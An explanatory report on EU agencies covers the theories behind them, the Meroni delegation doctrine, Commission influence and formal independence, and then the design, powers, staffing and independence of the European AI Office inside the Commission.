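# EU agencies and the institutional design of the European AI Office

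## What is an EU agency, and why does the EU create them?

An EU agency is a public body that the EU creates by legislation to do a defined job. It has its own legal personality, director and governing board, and is separate from the European Commission's departments. Examples include the European Medicines Agency in Amsterdam and Frontex, the border agency in Warsaw. The EU also has agencies for aviation safety, chemicals, food and banking, among other areas. Political scientists call the growing transfer of public tasks to such bodies agencification. For its AI Act, however, the EU chose an AI Office inside the Commission.

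Three institutions decide whether to create an agency. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, manages policies and the budget, and enforces some rules itself. The Council, where national ministers meet, and the directly elected Parliament jointly adopt the laws. According to the European Union's *Set-up and location* page, the member states then implement those laws and the Commission ensures that they do so properly. This arrangement works badly when a task needs the same expertise, or the same answer, in all 27 member states.

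### Four ways to organise an EU task

The simplest option is a Commission department. Its staff answer to a commissioner, and their decisions are legally the Commission's. Some plans for a separate body result in a department instead. The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, created in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, is a Commission department despite its name.

An executive agency is a separate legal person that runs spending programmes for the Commission and stays under its responsibility. Koenig (2017), in *Managing Policy*, traces the form to the resignation of Jacques Santer's Commission amid accusations of fraud and nepotism. Until then, the Commission had outsourced programme management to private "technical assistance offices". Council Regulation 58/2003 let the Commission replace them with public bodies, each with a limited life that the Commission can extend.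 The form was also attractive because an executive agency's running costs come out of the programmes it manages, so they do not count against the ceiling on the Commission's own administrative spending. Executive agency staff grew from 33 in 2004 to 2,055 in 2016.

An EU agency, in the sense used here, is what EU documents call a "decentralised agency". A regulation of the Parliament and the Council normally establishes it, it has no end date, and representatives of the member states and usually the Commission sit on its board. Some agencies only collect information. Others, such as the European Food Safety Authority, give scientific opinions on which the Commission then acts. A minority take binding decisions, such as registering a trademark or certifying an aircraft. Vos (2018) counted eight such agencies in *EU agencies on the move*.

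The loosest form is a network of national authorities. The regulators of each country meet, compare notes and agree on guidance, which they may or may not apply at home. Networks and agencies overlap. Schout (2018), in *EU agencies after 25 years*, describes most EU agencies as hubs that depend on their national counterparts, and Vos calls the food authority a first among equals. Telecoms has a hybrid, in which the national regulators form a network called BEREC and the EU agency in Riga exists only to support it.

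### How many there are, and when they came

The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU agencies for the 2024 financial year* (2025) lists 33 decentralised agencies. The new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, which the audit does not cover, brings the total to 34. AMLA was still being set up in 2025. According to its *2025 Annual Report Key Achievements* (2026), the first six delegates from national financial intelligence units had joined by the end of that year, and a questionnaire to national supervisors had received more than 120 responses.

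Any such total depends on which bodies are counted. The auditors put the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, among four "other bodies", while Vos treats it as an agency. The auditors also leave out three foreign-policy and defence agencies, which the member states fund directly. The audit covers 43 organisations, including the six executive agencies and the four other bodies. Together they have a budget of €5.3 billion and 17,037 staff, about 19% of everyone who works for the EU, compared with 49% at the Commission. They vary widely in size. Frontex employs 2,545 people, and the European Institute for Gender Equality employs 44.

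The EU created its first two agencies in 1975, for vocational training and for living and working conditions, and then no more for fifteen years. A second wave in the early 1990s accompanied the completion of the single market and included the environment and medicines agencies. The third wave was the largest, with at least 20 new agencies in the 2000s. Vos ties it to mad cow disease, the sinking of the oil tanker Erika and the collapse of the Santer Commission, which had damaged trust in EU regulation. In response to the financial crisis, the EU then created three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, and later the Single Resolution Board. It has created few agencies since, among them a labour authority in 2019 and the anti-money laundering authority, AMLA, in 2024.

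For most of the history of its agencies, the EU had no general plan for them. The Commission, Council and Parliament argued for almost ten years over a common framework, and in 2012 they agreed on a non-binding one.

### Independence as a promise

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, whose work in the 1990s set the terms of the debate, explained agencies as a way for politicians to make credible promises. A government that writes a strict rule today may be tempted to bend it before the next election, or to go easy on a national firm. Companies and other governments know this, so they take the rule less seriously. Having it applied by experts who don't face elections makes the promise believable. Vos summarises the more mundane half of the argument, which is that modern regulation is too technical for an organisation headed by politicians, and that delegation frees the Commission for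 its core tasks.

If this is right, agencies should appear where the temptation to interfere is strong, and their founding rules should protect them from interference. The Commission has at least described agencies this way, calling the independence of their technical assessments "their real raison d'être" in 2002. The timing of the third wave also fits, since politicians' assurances are less credible during a food safety scandal.

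The design of EU agencies fits this explanation much less well. Governments that wanted to commit themselves to a policy would be unlikely to put their own representatives on an agency's board, yet they do so in many agencies. Vos observes that the EU deliberately made its agencies less independent than American agencies, and that they depend mainly on the Commission. Most cannot make binding decisions, and the translation centre in Luxembourg does not seem to make any promise more credible.

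The Commission openly described itself as political under Jean-Claude Juncker, its president from 2014 to 2019. By Majone's logic, that should have raised the demand for independent bodies, but the national and EU officials Schout interviewed said they tried to avoid new agencies. Schout suggests that agencification was partly a fashion, which the EU picked up from the public-management reforms of around 1990 and then dropped. This may be too strong, given the creation of the labour authority and AMLA, but credibility alone doesn't easily explain the officials' reluctance.

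### Capacity without a stronger Commission

R. Daniel Kelemen gave a political explanation in a 2002 article, where he argued that agencies are a compromise between national governments and the Commission. In his account, the governments agree that a task needs doing at EU level but do not want the Commission to do it, so they create a separate body and keep seats on its board. The Commission would rather have the power itself but accepts the agency as second best.

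This explains the boards, which Majone's theory does not. It also predicts that agencies will appear in fields where governments guard their powers jealously. Vos gives the strengthening of Frontex and of the police agency Europol during the refugee crisis as examples. Schout adds evidence from the euro crisis, when governments set up their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, outside the Commission's reach. After fierce negotiations, they also gave banking supervision to the European Central Bank because they did not trust the Commission with it.

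The theory explains later events less well. If the aim was to keep the Commission from growing stronger, the results are mixed at best, because research that Vos reviews finds that agencies lean more towards the Commission than towards any other master. Mark Thatcher, whose 2011 study Schout cites, found the Commission willing to create agencies when doing so increased its own powers, which does not quite fit the idea that it accepted them as second best. Kelemen's account of agencies as a compromise also does not explain why governments sometimes give a new task directly to the Commission, as they did with the AI Office.

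Kelemen and Andy Tarrant refined the argument in a 2011 article. They argued that governments prefer a weak network when a regulator's decisions would shift money or jobs between countries, because a network cannot overrule them, and that they will accept an agency when the stakes are lower. Their argument fits telecoms more easily than finance. The Commission proposed a European telecoms authority in 2007, but the governments and Parliament settled for BEREC, whose support agency had 46 staff at the end of 2024.

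### Networks that turn into agencies

In 2001 the EU set up the Committee of European Securities Regulators, in which national market supervisors advised the Commission and agreed on non-binding guidance. Kelemen and Tarrant would predict a weak network like this, because so much business was at stake between London, Paris and Frankfurt. In 2009, after the financial crisis hit, an expert group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended turning the committee into an authority. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) replaced it in January 2011, even though the distributive stakes had, if anything, risen.

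In 2011, David Levi-Faur described such changes as a pattern in which networks become agencies, and the agencies keep working through the networks they absorbed. ESMA fits this pattern closely, since the heads of the national supervisors hold the votes on its main board. Vos gives older examples, including the aviation agency, which replaced a joint body of national aviation authorities, and the medicines agency, which took over from an expert committee.

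On this account, new agencies should appear where an existing network has run into its limits. But the account doesn't explain when this happens, or why securities regulators moved from a network to an agency while telecoms regulators did not; BEREC has remained a network since 2009. A crisis seems to explain the difference. That would also save Kelemen and Tarrant's argument, since governments would resist a strong regulator until the harm from not having one became visible, and would still keep the votes when they created it.

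National prestige is also a factor. Governments compete to host agencies, and by 2024 every member state except Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania hosted at least one of the bodies that the European Court of Auditors examined.

### How much power an agency may have

No article in the treaties explicitly allows the EU to create agencies. In the 1990s the Council insisted on using a catch-all article that required unanimity. It later accepted the ordinary articles on transport, the environment or the internal market, which require only a qualified majority. The United Kingdom challenged the use of the internal-market article for the cybersecurity agency ENISA and lost in 2006. The Court of Justice held that lawmakers may use that article to create a body that helps to implement a process of harmonisation, provided that its tasks relate closely to the harmonising laws.

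The question of what powers such a body may hold goes back to the 1950s, when the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the Commission's forerunner, left the running of a scrap-metal scheme to organisations under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested the resulting charges. In its 1958 judgment, the Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use can be checked against set criteria, but not wide discretion. Delegating wide discretion would let the delegate's choices replace the institution's own and upset the treaty's balance between the institutions. Vos lists the further conditions: an institution cannot delegate more power than it has, the delegate must give reasons and face judicial control as the institution would, and the institution must continue to supervise the delegate.

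In Romano (1981), a pensioner disputed an exchange rate that a Belgian insurance institute had taken from a decision by an administrative commission on migrant workers' social security. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a commission to adopt acts having the force of law. Together, the two rulings seemed to limit agencies to giving advice and making routine decisions.

Lawmakers nevertheless went further in a 2012 regulation on short selling, which is the sale of borrowed securities in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The regulation allowed ESMA to prohibit or restrict the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul this power. It argued that ESMA had too much discretion under Meroni, that Romano ruled out binding measures of this kind, and that Articles 290 and 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserved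 such delegated powers for the Commission. It also disputed the use of the internal-market article, and the Court's Advocate General, Niilo Jääskinen, agreed on that point.

In January 2014 the Court rejected every plea. Unlike the bodies in Meroni, ESMA was an EU entity that the legislature had created. Its discretion was limited, because it could act only against a threat to the markets or to financial stability, and only under conditions set out in the regulation. As for Romano, the treaties now let the courts review agency acts that affect third parties, which presupposes that agencies can adopt such acts. The Court used the same inference to reject the argument based on Articles 290 and 291.

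Lawyers disagree about how much of Meroni survives, and some think the doctrine no longer holds. Vos takes a middle position, which she calls "Meroni 2.0". In her view the limit survives, but it now permits discretion that is circumscribed by law and open to review by the courts. She welcomes the practical result but doubts the reasoning. Banning short selling in a crisis is an economic and political choice, even if the law sets many criteria for it. And in a 2013 case, the General Court, the EU's lower court, had already accepted that the chemicals agency had broad discretion involving "political, economic and social choices", which judges would review only for manifest error. If review is that light, it is a weak safeguard for a wider delegation.

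The Court of Justice returned to Meroni in June 2024, in a case about the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board had drawn up the scheme and the Commission had endorsed it. The Court held that only the endorsement gave the scheme binding legal effect, so the challenge had to be brought against the Commission. The ruling is difficult to reconcile with the view that Meroni is no longer good law.

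## Who controls EU agencies, and does independence improve their work?

Most research finds that the Commission has more influence over EU agencies than its votes on their boards suggest. National governments hold most of the seats on a typical agency's board and the Commission has only a few, so under the founding regulations the governments are formally in charge.

### The Commission's influence

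In *EU-level Agencies*, Egeberg and Trondal (2010) asked whether agencies act as tools of national governments or help to build an executive centre at EU level, meaning an administration that can act fairly independently of the governments and the Council. An agency could contribute to such a centre even if it stayed close to the Commission. They surveyed senior agency officials online, measured the agencies' relationships along several dimensions, and found that the Commission was "by far the most important partner".

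EU agencies dealt most closely with the Commission, then with national agencies, partly bypassing national ministries. This distinction matters because "the member states" covers both national agencies and ministries. If an EU agency works every day with a country's medicines regulator but rarely speaks to its health ministry, the government has less control than its seat on the board implies. Ministries and the Council strengthened their position when an agency handled regulation or politically contested issues, though not at the Commission's expense.

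The Commission can be an important partner to an agency without controlling it. Officials may talk to the Commission constantly because it needs their data, and a survey of officials can't show whether anyone changed a decision as a result. In *The Quest for Order*, Egeberg, Trondal and Vestlund (2014) partly filled this gap with new data on how agencies relate to the Commission's departments. They found that agencies had become integral to the departments' work in making and implementing policy, and interpreted this as a centralisation of EU executive power. That reading is plausible, but a department that builds an agency's advice into its proposals may be relying on the agency rather than steering it.

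Egeberg and Trondal wrote in 2010 and again in 2014 that the jury was still out on where agencies belong. Their review of the field, *Researching European Union Agencies* (2017), found the jury "still partly out on most topics", but concluded that agencies relate more closely to the Commission than to any other institution.

Font (2015), who is outside this group, reached a similar result with different respondents. For *Policy properties and political influence in post-delegation*, she surveyed the national representatives on agency boards between April and August 2011, asking them to rate each institution's influence on their agency's major decisions from 1 to 5. In the 168 responses she analysed, from 23 agencies, the Commission averaged 3.91, the member states 3.49 and the Parliament 2.63. The gap between the Commission and the member states is modest but larger than the margin of error.

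These respondents were the governments' own appointees, and they rated the Commission as more powerful than the governments. Font warns that their answers could be biased either way, since national members might exaggerate their own side's power or, if they resented the Commission, the Commission's. Only about 28% of the people she approached are in the final sample, and some agencies supplied only one response. The figures are good evidence that the Commission has more power than its formal position on the boards suggests, but they can't be used to rank individual agencies.

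Font's results on regulation differ from Egeberg and Trondal's. In agencies whose main task was regulation, the odds of a higher influence rating for the Commission were a little under half those in other agencies, and for Parliament about a third. She found no sign that the member states had correspondingly more influence. Font used staff size as a rough measure of how complex an agency's work is, and the member states had less influence in agencies with larger staffs. Her statistical models explained little of the variation in influence, so much of what determines it is outside them.

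Her nine interviews about three transport agencies help explain the pattern. The same Commission department oversees the agencies for aviation, maritime safety and railways, but its influence was weakest at the aviation agency, which had the strongest regulatory powers of the three. The aviation agency's board appointed the director and the heads of its main divisions, whereas the Commission ran the selection procedures at the other two. The aviation agency also inspected national authorities, and its findings could lead the Commission to challenge a member state for breaking EU law. Governments with a lot at stake therefore kept in regular contact with the agency's managers and used the board to defend themselves. The Commission sometimes lost board votes.

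On the railway agency's board, the Commission had four votes and the member states had 27. A Commission official told Font that the imbalance made no difference, because "we never vote, we always find consensus". The official also thought the board had "no role at all" in real life. A national representative said it was sometimes difficult to tell the maritime agency and the Commission apart.

### Control and accountability

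If nobody can tell an agency from the Commission, it is hard to know who should answer for the agency's decisions. Madalina Busuioc distinguishes accountability from control in her work on EU agencies, including her 2013 book *European Agencies: Law and Practices of Accountability*. Control means steering an agency before or while it acts, for instance by giving instructions, vetoing a plan or choosing the director. Accountability comes afterwards, when the agency has to explain and justify what it did to a forum such as a board, a parliamentary committee or a court. The forum can ask questions, pass judgment and possibly impose consequences.

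On this view an agency can be both independent and accountable. A minister who calls the director to stop an inspection exercises control, while a committee that makes the director defend the inspection afterwards holds the agency to account. Control can even weaken accountability. If a director quietly follows the Commission's wishes, a hearing on the decision will question the director rather than the Commission.

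Busuioc compared the legal rules with what people told her in interviews and found that practice often departed from the rules. Font notes that several researchers, including Busuioc, found that the Commission had more influence over certain agencies than their mandates gave it. Boards used their powers badly, and some national representatives came to meetings without enough preparation or knowledge to question the agency's management.

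Other studies Font cites found that some members also had no clear instructions from home. In her own interviews, she found that some members of the maritime agency's board kept quiet because they did not want the Commission to point out that their country might be breaking a safety directive. They are supposed to supervise an agency that inspects their own governments, so it isn't surprising that they are cautious.

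Parliament has little control over most agencies and relies mainly on accountability. It can question directors, and it votes each year on whether to approve how an agency spent its budget. According to Busuioc, committee hearings, like agency boards, achieve little unless the members take an interest in the agency. Interviews are good at uncovering such problems, but much worse at showing how common they are across more than thirty agencies.

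### Two kinds of formal independence

Font also tested whether agencies with more formal independence were under less political influence, but could not confirm this for influence from the Commission, the member states or Parliament. One possible reason is that she used a single score for formal independence. An agency that sets its own priorities but whose director was picked by the Commission could get the same score as one that freely chooses its director but has no say over its priorities.

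*The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues, 2024) divides its independence score into two parts. Decision-maker independence covers who selects and removes the director and board members, and how long they serve. Decision-making independence covers the agency's freedom to set its own priorities, work programme and procedures, and to hire staff.

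Rittberger and colleagues made this distinction to address a problem in the theory of delegation. Politicians want an agency to be competent, but an agency that knows more than they do is hard to control. If politicians control it tightly, its staff have less reason to develop expertise, since someone else will make the decisions. Rittberger and colleagues argue that lawmakers can ease this dilemma by giving an agency freedom on one dimension and keeping control on the other.

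To test this, they coded the founding regulations of all 38 agencies, including later amendments. The index has 24 items, each scored from 0 to 1, in five categories. Two categories, on the director and the board, make up decision-maker independence. The other three make up decision-making independence and cover general matters such as reporting duties, policy matters such as whether another body can overrule the agency, and management matters such as hiring. An agency's score on each dimension is the average of its scores in that dimension's categories. The mean across all agencies was 0.52 on both dimensions, but averages varied considerably between agencies with different tasks.

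| Main task | Agencies | Example | Independence of the people | Independence over priorities and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation: preparing rules | 6 | European Banking Authority | Highest of the four types | Highest of the four types |
| Authorisation: preparing rules and applying them case by case | 7 | European Medicines Agency | Lowest of the four types | Fairly high |
| Implementation: helping to carry out EU rules | 14 | European Asylum Support Office | Higher than over priorities and procedures | Lower than for the people |
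| Information: collecting and spreading data | 11 | European Environment Agency | Higher than over priorities and procedures | Lower than for the people |

Rittberger and colleagues explain the differences by who bears the burden of a decision. A banking rule applies to a whole group of firms, so the burden is spread out and lawmakers can leave the agency alone. Refusing to authorise a medicine harms one company, and perhaps one country. An authorisation agency has to be able to make such judgments, so lawmakers leave it free to work but keep control over the people in charge. With agencies that implement policy, they do the reverse. Sending border guards to Greece has immediate consequences for Greece, so lawmakers restrict the agency's freedom to launch operations while giving its staff room to point out problems.

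A single independence score would hide how differently the European Medicines Agency and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre are designed, because their overall independence is the same. The medicines agency is very free to set its priorities and internal processes, but lawmakers keep fairly tight control over its decision-makers, and it has to rely on experts whom national authorities nominate. The cybersecurity centre's staff are fairly independent and have more reason to build up their own expertise, but the centre has limited freedom to act on it.

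An agency's task explains much of the pattern, but there are exceptions. BEREC, the telecoms body, is less independent than the other regulation agencies. The food safety authority is the only authorisation agency whose people are more independent than its procedures. The people at implementation agencies are expected to be more independent than the procedures, but this is not the case at five of the 14. Rittberger and colleagues suggest that lawmakers limited the independence of the people at the translation centre, the labour authority and the satellite agency because little was at stake for particular countries, and at Frontex because a great deal was. Either explanation may be right, but a theory that can explain the same exception by both low and high stakes is hard to test on groups this small.

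The scoring of boards is also open to dispute. The index treats a board made up mainly of national regulators as more favourable to independence than one whose members the EU institutions select. That makes sense if the worry is interference from the Commission or from ministers, but less sense if the worry is that national regulators will protect their own authority, as the aviation agency's board members tried to do.

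The index measures only rules. Rittberger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without testing it, that formal independence encourages staff to develop expertise. Their data show how lawmakers distribute control on paper, but cannot show whether the medicines agency makes better decisions than it would under another design.

### Does independence improve regulation?

Most of the evidence on whether independence improves an agency's work comes from studies of national regulators, especially competition authorities, which police mergers and cartels. Many countries have one and they do roughly the same job, so researchers can compare them. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reviews several such studies while arguing for a new EU agency, and describes the empirical evidence as limited.

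The result most favourable to formal independence comes from Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty, who studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries in 2018. Authorities with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their enforcement and regulatory work, and the effect was highly significant. Larger authorities also ranked higher. However, an authority may earn a better reputation partly because people know it is independent. Comparisons between countries are also weakened because a country with capable courts and an honest civil service may be more likely to make its regulators independent, and more likely to have good regulators whether or not it does.

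A 2010 study by Ma found that independence improved antitrust and merger enforcement when it was real as well as formal. The benefit disappeared where a government granted independence on paper but kept some political control over the authority, a finding Guidi confirmed in 2015.

This can be reconciled with Koop and Hanretty's finding that formal rules matter if formal independence usually brings some real independence. A study of formal rules would then pick up the benefit without showing that real independence was the cause. Whether formal independence usually has this effect is unsettled. Some of the studies Font reviews find that it is an important influence on how freely an agency acts, while others find no connection.

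Legal independence can fail to have any effect. A director who wants a second term has reason to please whoever will decide on it, even if nobody is allowed to give instructions. A board can hold a large majority of votes and never use it, as at the railway agency. A department that cannot overrule an agency can still make its work harder. According to Rittberger and colleagues, the European Environment Agency's work was complicated by disputes in its early years with the responsible Commission department over its course of action.

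Control over money and staff can also limit an agency's independence. The European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020) warned that agencies risked having too little money and too few staff. An agency that is free to open any investigation it likes is not very independent if it has the resources for only two. This is also a reason to take Koop and Hanretty's finding about size seriously, because a government could give a regulator excellent legal protection but make it largely ineffective by keeping the regulator small.

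Pressure can also come from companies. Bruegel cites a 2019 study by Lambert, who found regulators 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. It also cites research that found gentler antitrust reviews for American mergers in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on the committees overseeing antitrust. These findings support Bruegel's argument that political interference distorts enforcement. But US law had given several bank and antitrust regulators some independence from the president, so the findings are also evidence that a regulator with such independence is still open to lobbying and to pressure from legislators.

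Outside competition policy the results are weaker. Bruegel cites a 2022 literature survey by Koop and Jacint Jordana, which found that studies of utilities and financial services tended to show either a significant improvement from independence or no significant effect. This is mildly encouraging, but it is a thin basis for Bruegel's conclusion that moving digital enforcement to an independent authority "would greatly improve" its quality. The studies show that real independence often helps, but they give little idea of how much it would help a new body in another field.

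They are harder still to apply to EU agencies. A national competition authority needs protection mainly from one government, so the meaning of independence is fairly clear. An EU agency has the Commission, the Council, Parliament and 27 governments above it. If Egeberg and Trondal are right, the same agency can be well protected from the governments and closely tied to the Commission. It would count as independent if the concern is a government shielding its national champion, but not if the concern is the Commission sacrificing enforcement for some other political goal.

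There is also no EU equivalent of the rankings that Koop and Hanretty used. EU agencies do such different work that the European Court of Auditors found their overall performance difficult to evaluate. Comparing one EU agency with national regulators in the same field would be more informative than comparing, say, Frontex with the translation centre, but it would have to take into account that many EU agencies only give advice. A bad Commission decision about a genetically modified crop, for example, may have nothing to do with how independent the food safety authority was.

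## How is the AI Office built, and why is it inside the Commission?

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. It has no legal personality and no governing board. What the AI Act calls a decision of the AI Office is legally a decision of the Commission. Lawmakers considered two other designs before settling on this one.

### From a Board to an Office

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no AI Office. National authorities would enforce the Act, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would help them apply it consistently. The Board would essentially be a network of those authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, chaired by the Commission. In December 2022 the Council asked for a more autonomous Board but kept the basic design.

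In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament replaced the Board with a stronger body, an independent AI Office with legal personality. The Office would have been an EU agency in all but name, though a weak one. It would mostly have advised, coordinated joint investigations and issued opinions, while national authorities handled enforcement.

By then ChatGPT had changed what the law had to cover. The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, such as sorting job applications. But a general-purpose AI model has no single use, and a few companies supply such models to the whole EU. In the political agreement of 8 December 2023, Parliament and the Council put the Commission in charge of supervising these models and kept a Board of member states. They gave the name Parliament had proposed, the AI Office, to a part of the Commission.

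The Commission set up the Office before the Act became law. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) says that the EU needed its own expertise on advanced models and the foundations of a single governance system, and that preparations for the Act had to start as soon as possible. These are good reasons for setting up a central body quickly, but they don't explain why it should not be an agency, so any explanation of that has to be inferred.

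Speed was probably one reason for putting the AI Office inside the Commission. The Commission could create an office within its own department, DG CONNECT, without a vote in Parliament or the Council, and the decision took effect on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the Act entered into force. A new agency takes longer to set up, as AMLA did. Cost may also have been a reason, since the Commission staffed the Office partly with officials it already employed. DG CONNECT also enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms, and some of their owners build AI models.

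The national governments' choice is harder to explain. In Kelemen's account, they prefer an agency because they do not want a stronger Commission, yet here they strengthened it. Perhaps they had less to protect because most leading model developers are American, although France had its own developer, Mistral. They also kept most AI systems, as opposed to models, under their own authorities.

### Who legally decides

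Article 3(47) of the Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission" (reproduced alongside the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*). So if the Act allows the AI Office to fine a company, the Commission imposes the fine, and the company has to sue the Commission to overturn it.

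The commissioners make the Commission's decisions as a body. They can decide by majority and can authorise one commissioner or a senior official to take more routine decisions. The Office's staff investigate and draft. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the Office supports and advises the Commission but issues no binding decisions of its own. They worried that outsiders would be unable to see how its advice had shaped a decision.

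The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the definition of the AI Office in Article 3(47) unchanged, so the Commission still decides. This is easy to miss because, under many of the regulation's provisions, the Office "may adopt a decision" or "shall adopt a decision", as if it were a separate authority. The Meroni doctrine's limits on delegation do not arise, because the Commission is not handing its discretion to an outside body.

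### The Board and the expert bodies

The member states take part through the AI Board. Under the adopted Act, as published by the Council of the EU, each appoints one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. One representative chairs the Board, and the representatives adopt its rules of procedure, including the detailed voting arrangements, by a two-thirds majority. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, which gives it some influence over what the Board discusses.

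The Board can issue recommendations and opinions on its own initiative and help national authorities work together. It cannot instruct the Commission or overturn a national decision. Novelli and colleagues contrast the Board with the European Data Protection Board, which can issue binding decisions in disputes between national authorities. That power mattered when the Irish regulator made contentious rulings on large technology companies.

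The 2026 amendments reduced the Board's role in assessing whether codes of practice for general-purpose models are adequate. Under the original Act, the Board made that assessment together with the AI Office. The Commission now makes it, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

Two other bodies give advice. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects in consultation with the Board. It can alert the Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Advisory Forum represents companies, civil society and academia. In November 2026 it elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

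### Powers over models and systems

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on them. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, and order corrective measures, including withdrawal from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million; the higher figure applies.

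An AI system is the product people actually use, such as a chatbot, and it may have a general-purpose model inside it. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The 2026 amending regulation gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups:

- systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA

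ChatGPT belongs to both groups because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If an unrelated company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the tool. National authorities also supervise employers that only use ChatGPT.

The first group has exceptions, mostly in fields with specialised supervisors. The exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, certain systems provided by police, border or financial bodies, and regulated products such as medical devices.

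An investigation of a system may begin with a simple request for information. The company does not have to reply, but it risks a fine if its reply is misleading. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer. Officials can also enter its premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

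The Office must give a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules. The company can offer commitments, such as changing how a feature works. The Office can make these binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them. Otherwise it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, or 3% for most other breaches, with fixed amounts as an alternative ceiling. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, to make a company cooperate. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine or penalty.

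Governments in the Council narrowed these powers during the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares two drafts from the Cypriot presidency. The earlier draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The later draft only allowed it to do so, and the final regulation keeps that wording. The later draft also clarified that companies could ignore simple requests, though it gave inspectors powers comparable to those in competition law.

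The final text also bars the Office from using a general power to get around the conditions on a specific one. The Office must notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office must announce within four months that it will or explain why it won't. The Commission has also drafted more detailed rules for the Office's enforcement proceedings, on which the Future of Life Institute commented in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

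Replacing the duty to open proceedings with discretion may have weakened the Office, but it lets the Commission leave a case alone even when it has good reason to suspect a breach. By Majone's logic, this makes the EU's promise to enforce the Act less credible, because the duty would have made it harder to drop a case against an American company during a trade dispute.

### How independent the Office is

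Rittberger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of formal independence for agencies, one for the people in charge and one for their priorities and procedures. The AI Office is not an agency, but judged by the same test it has little of either. The Commission appoints the Office's head the same way it appoints its other managers. The Act gives the head no fixed term or special protection from dismissal, and it gives Parliament and the member states no role in the appointment. Novelli and colleagues found no provisions in the Act or the founding decision on the Office's composition or the extent of its autonomy.

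DG CONNECT's annual management plan governs the Office's priorities. Under the founding decision, the Office's officials come from within DG CONNECT, and its operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme. Most EU agencies have at least moderate freedom on one of the two dimensions, but the Office has very little on either.

The Act requires more of the member states. Under Article 70, national authorities must act independently and impartially. Governments must give them adequate money and enough qualified permanent staff, and report to the Commission on these resources every two years. When Novelli and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Office had no equivalent guarantee of resources. The European Parliament and Council have since added one in a new paragraph of Article 64, but the guarantee is subject to the normal budget procedure and specifies no amount.

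The Office has some protection from national governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them, but it has none from the Commission's own political priorities. According to Uuk's summary of a *New York Times* investigation from September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. A government may reasonably weigh such risks when it writes a law, but it is more troubling if the same people weigh them when deciding whether a particular company has broken that law.

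### Promoting and policing AI

The Office is also supposed to help the AI industry grow. Under the European Commission's founding decision, it both investigates possible infringements and supports the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, partly for the sake of competitiveness. The 2026 amendments also allow it to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision before selling them.

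One argument for combining the two tasks is that officials who work with developers learn things an investigator needs to know. Another is that the Act itself aims both to encourage the use of AI and to make it safe. But a tough decision against a promising European company then sets back the office's other goal of promoting AI. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because critics doubted that one body could both promote nuclear power and regulate it.

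Moving the Office out of the Commission would not settle this, since lawmakers could also give an agency both tasks. They could also separate the tasks within the Commission. There has been too little enforcement so far to tell whether the promotional task has made the Office more lenient.

### Staff, enforcement and criticism

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Parliament before enforcement began that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people, and in September the *New York Times* reported about 40 in the safety unit. These may be different ways of counting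 the same people. By any of these counts, the team is about the size of the European Institute for Gender Equality.

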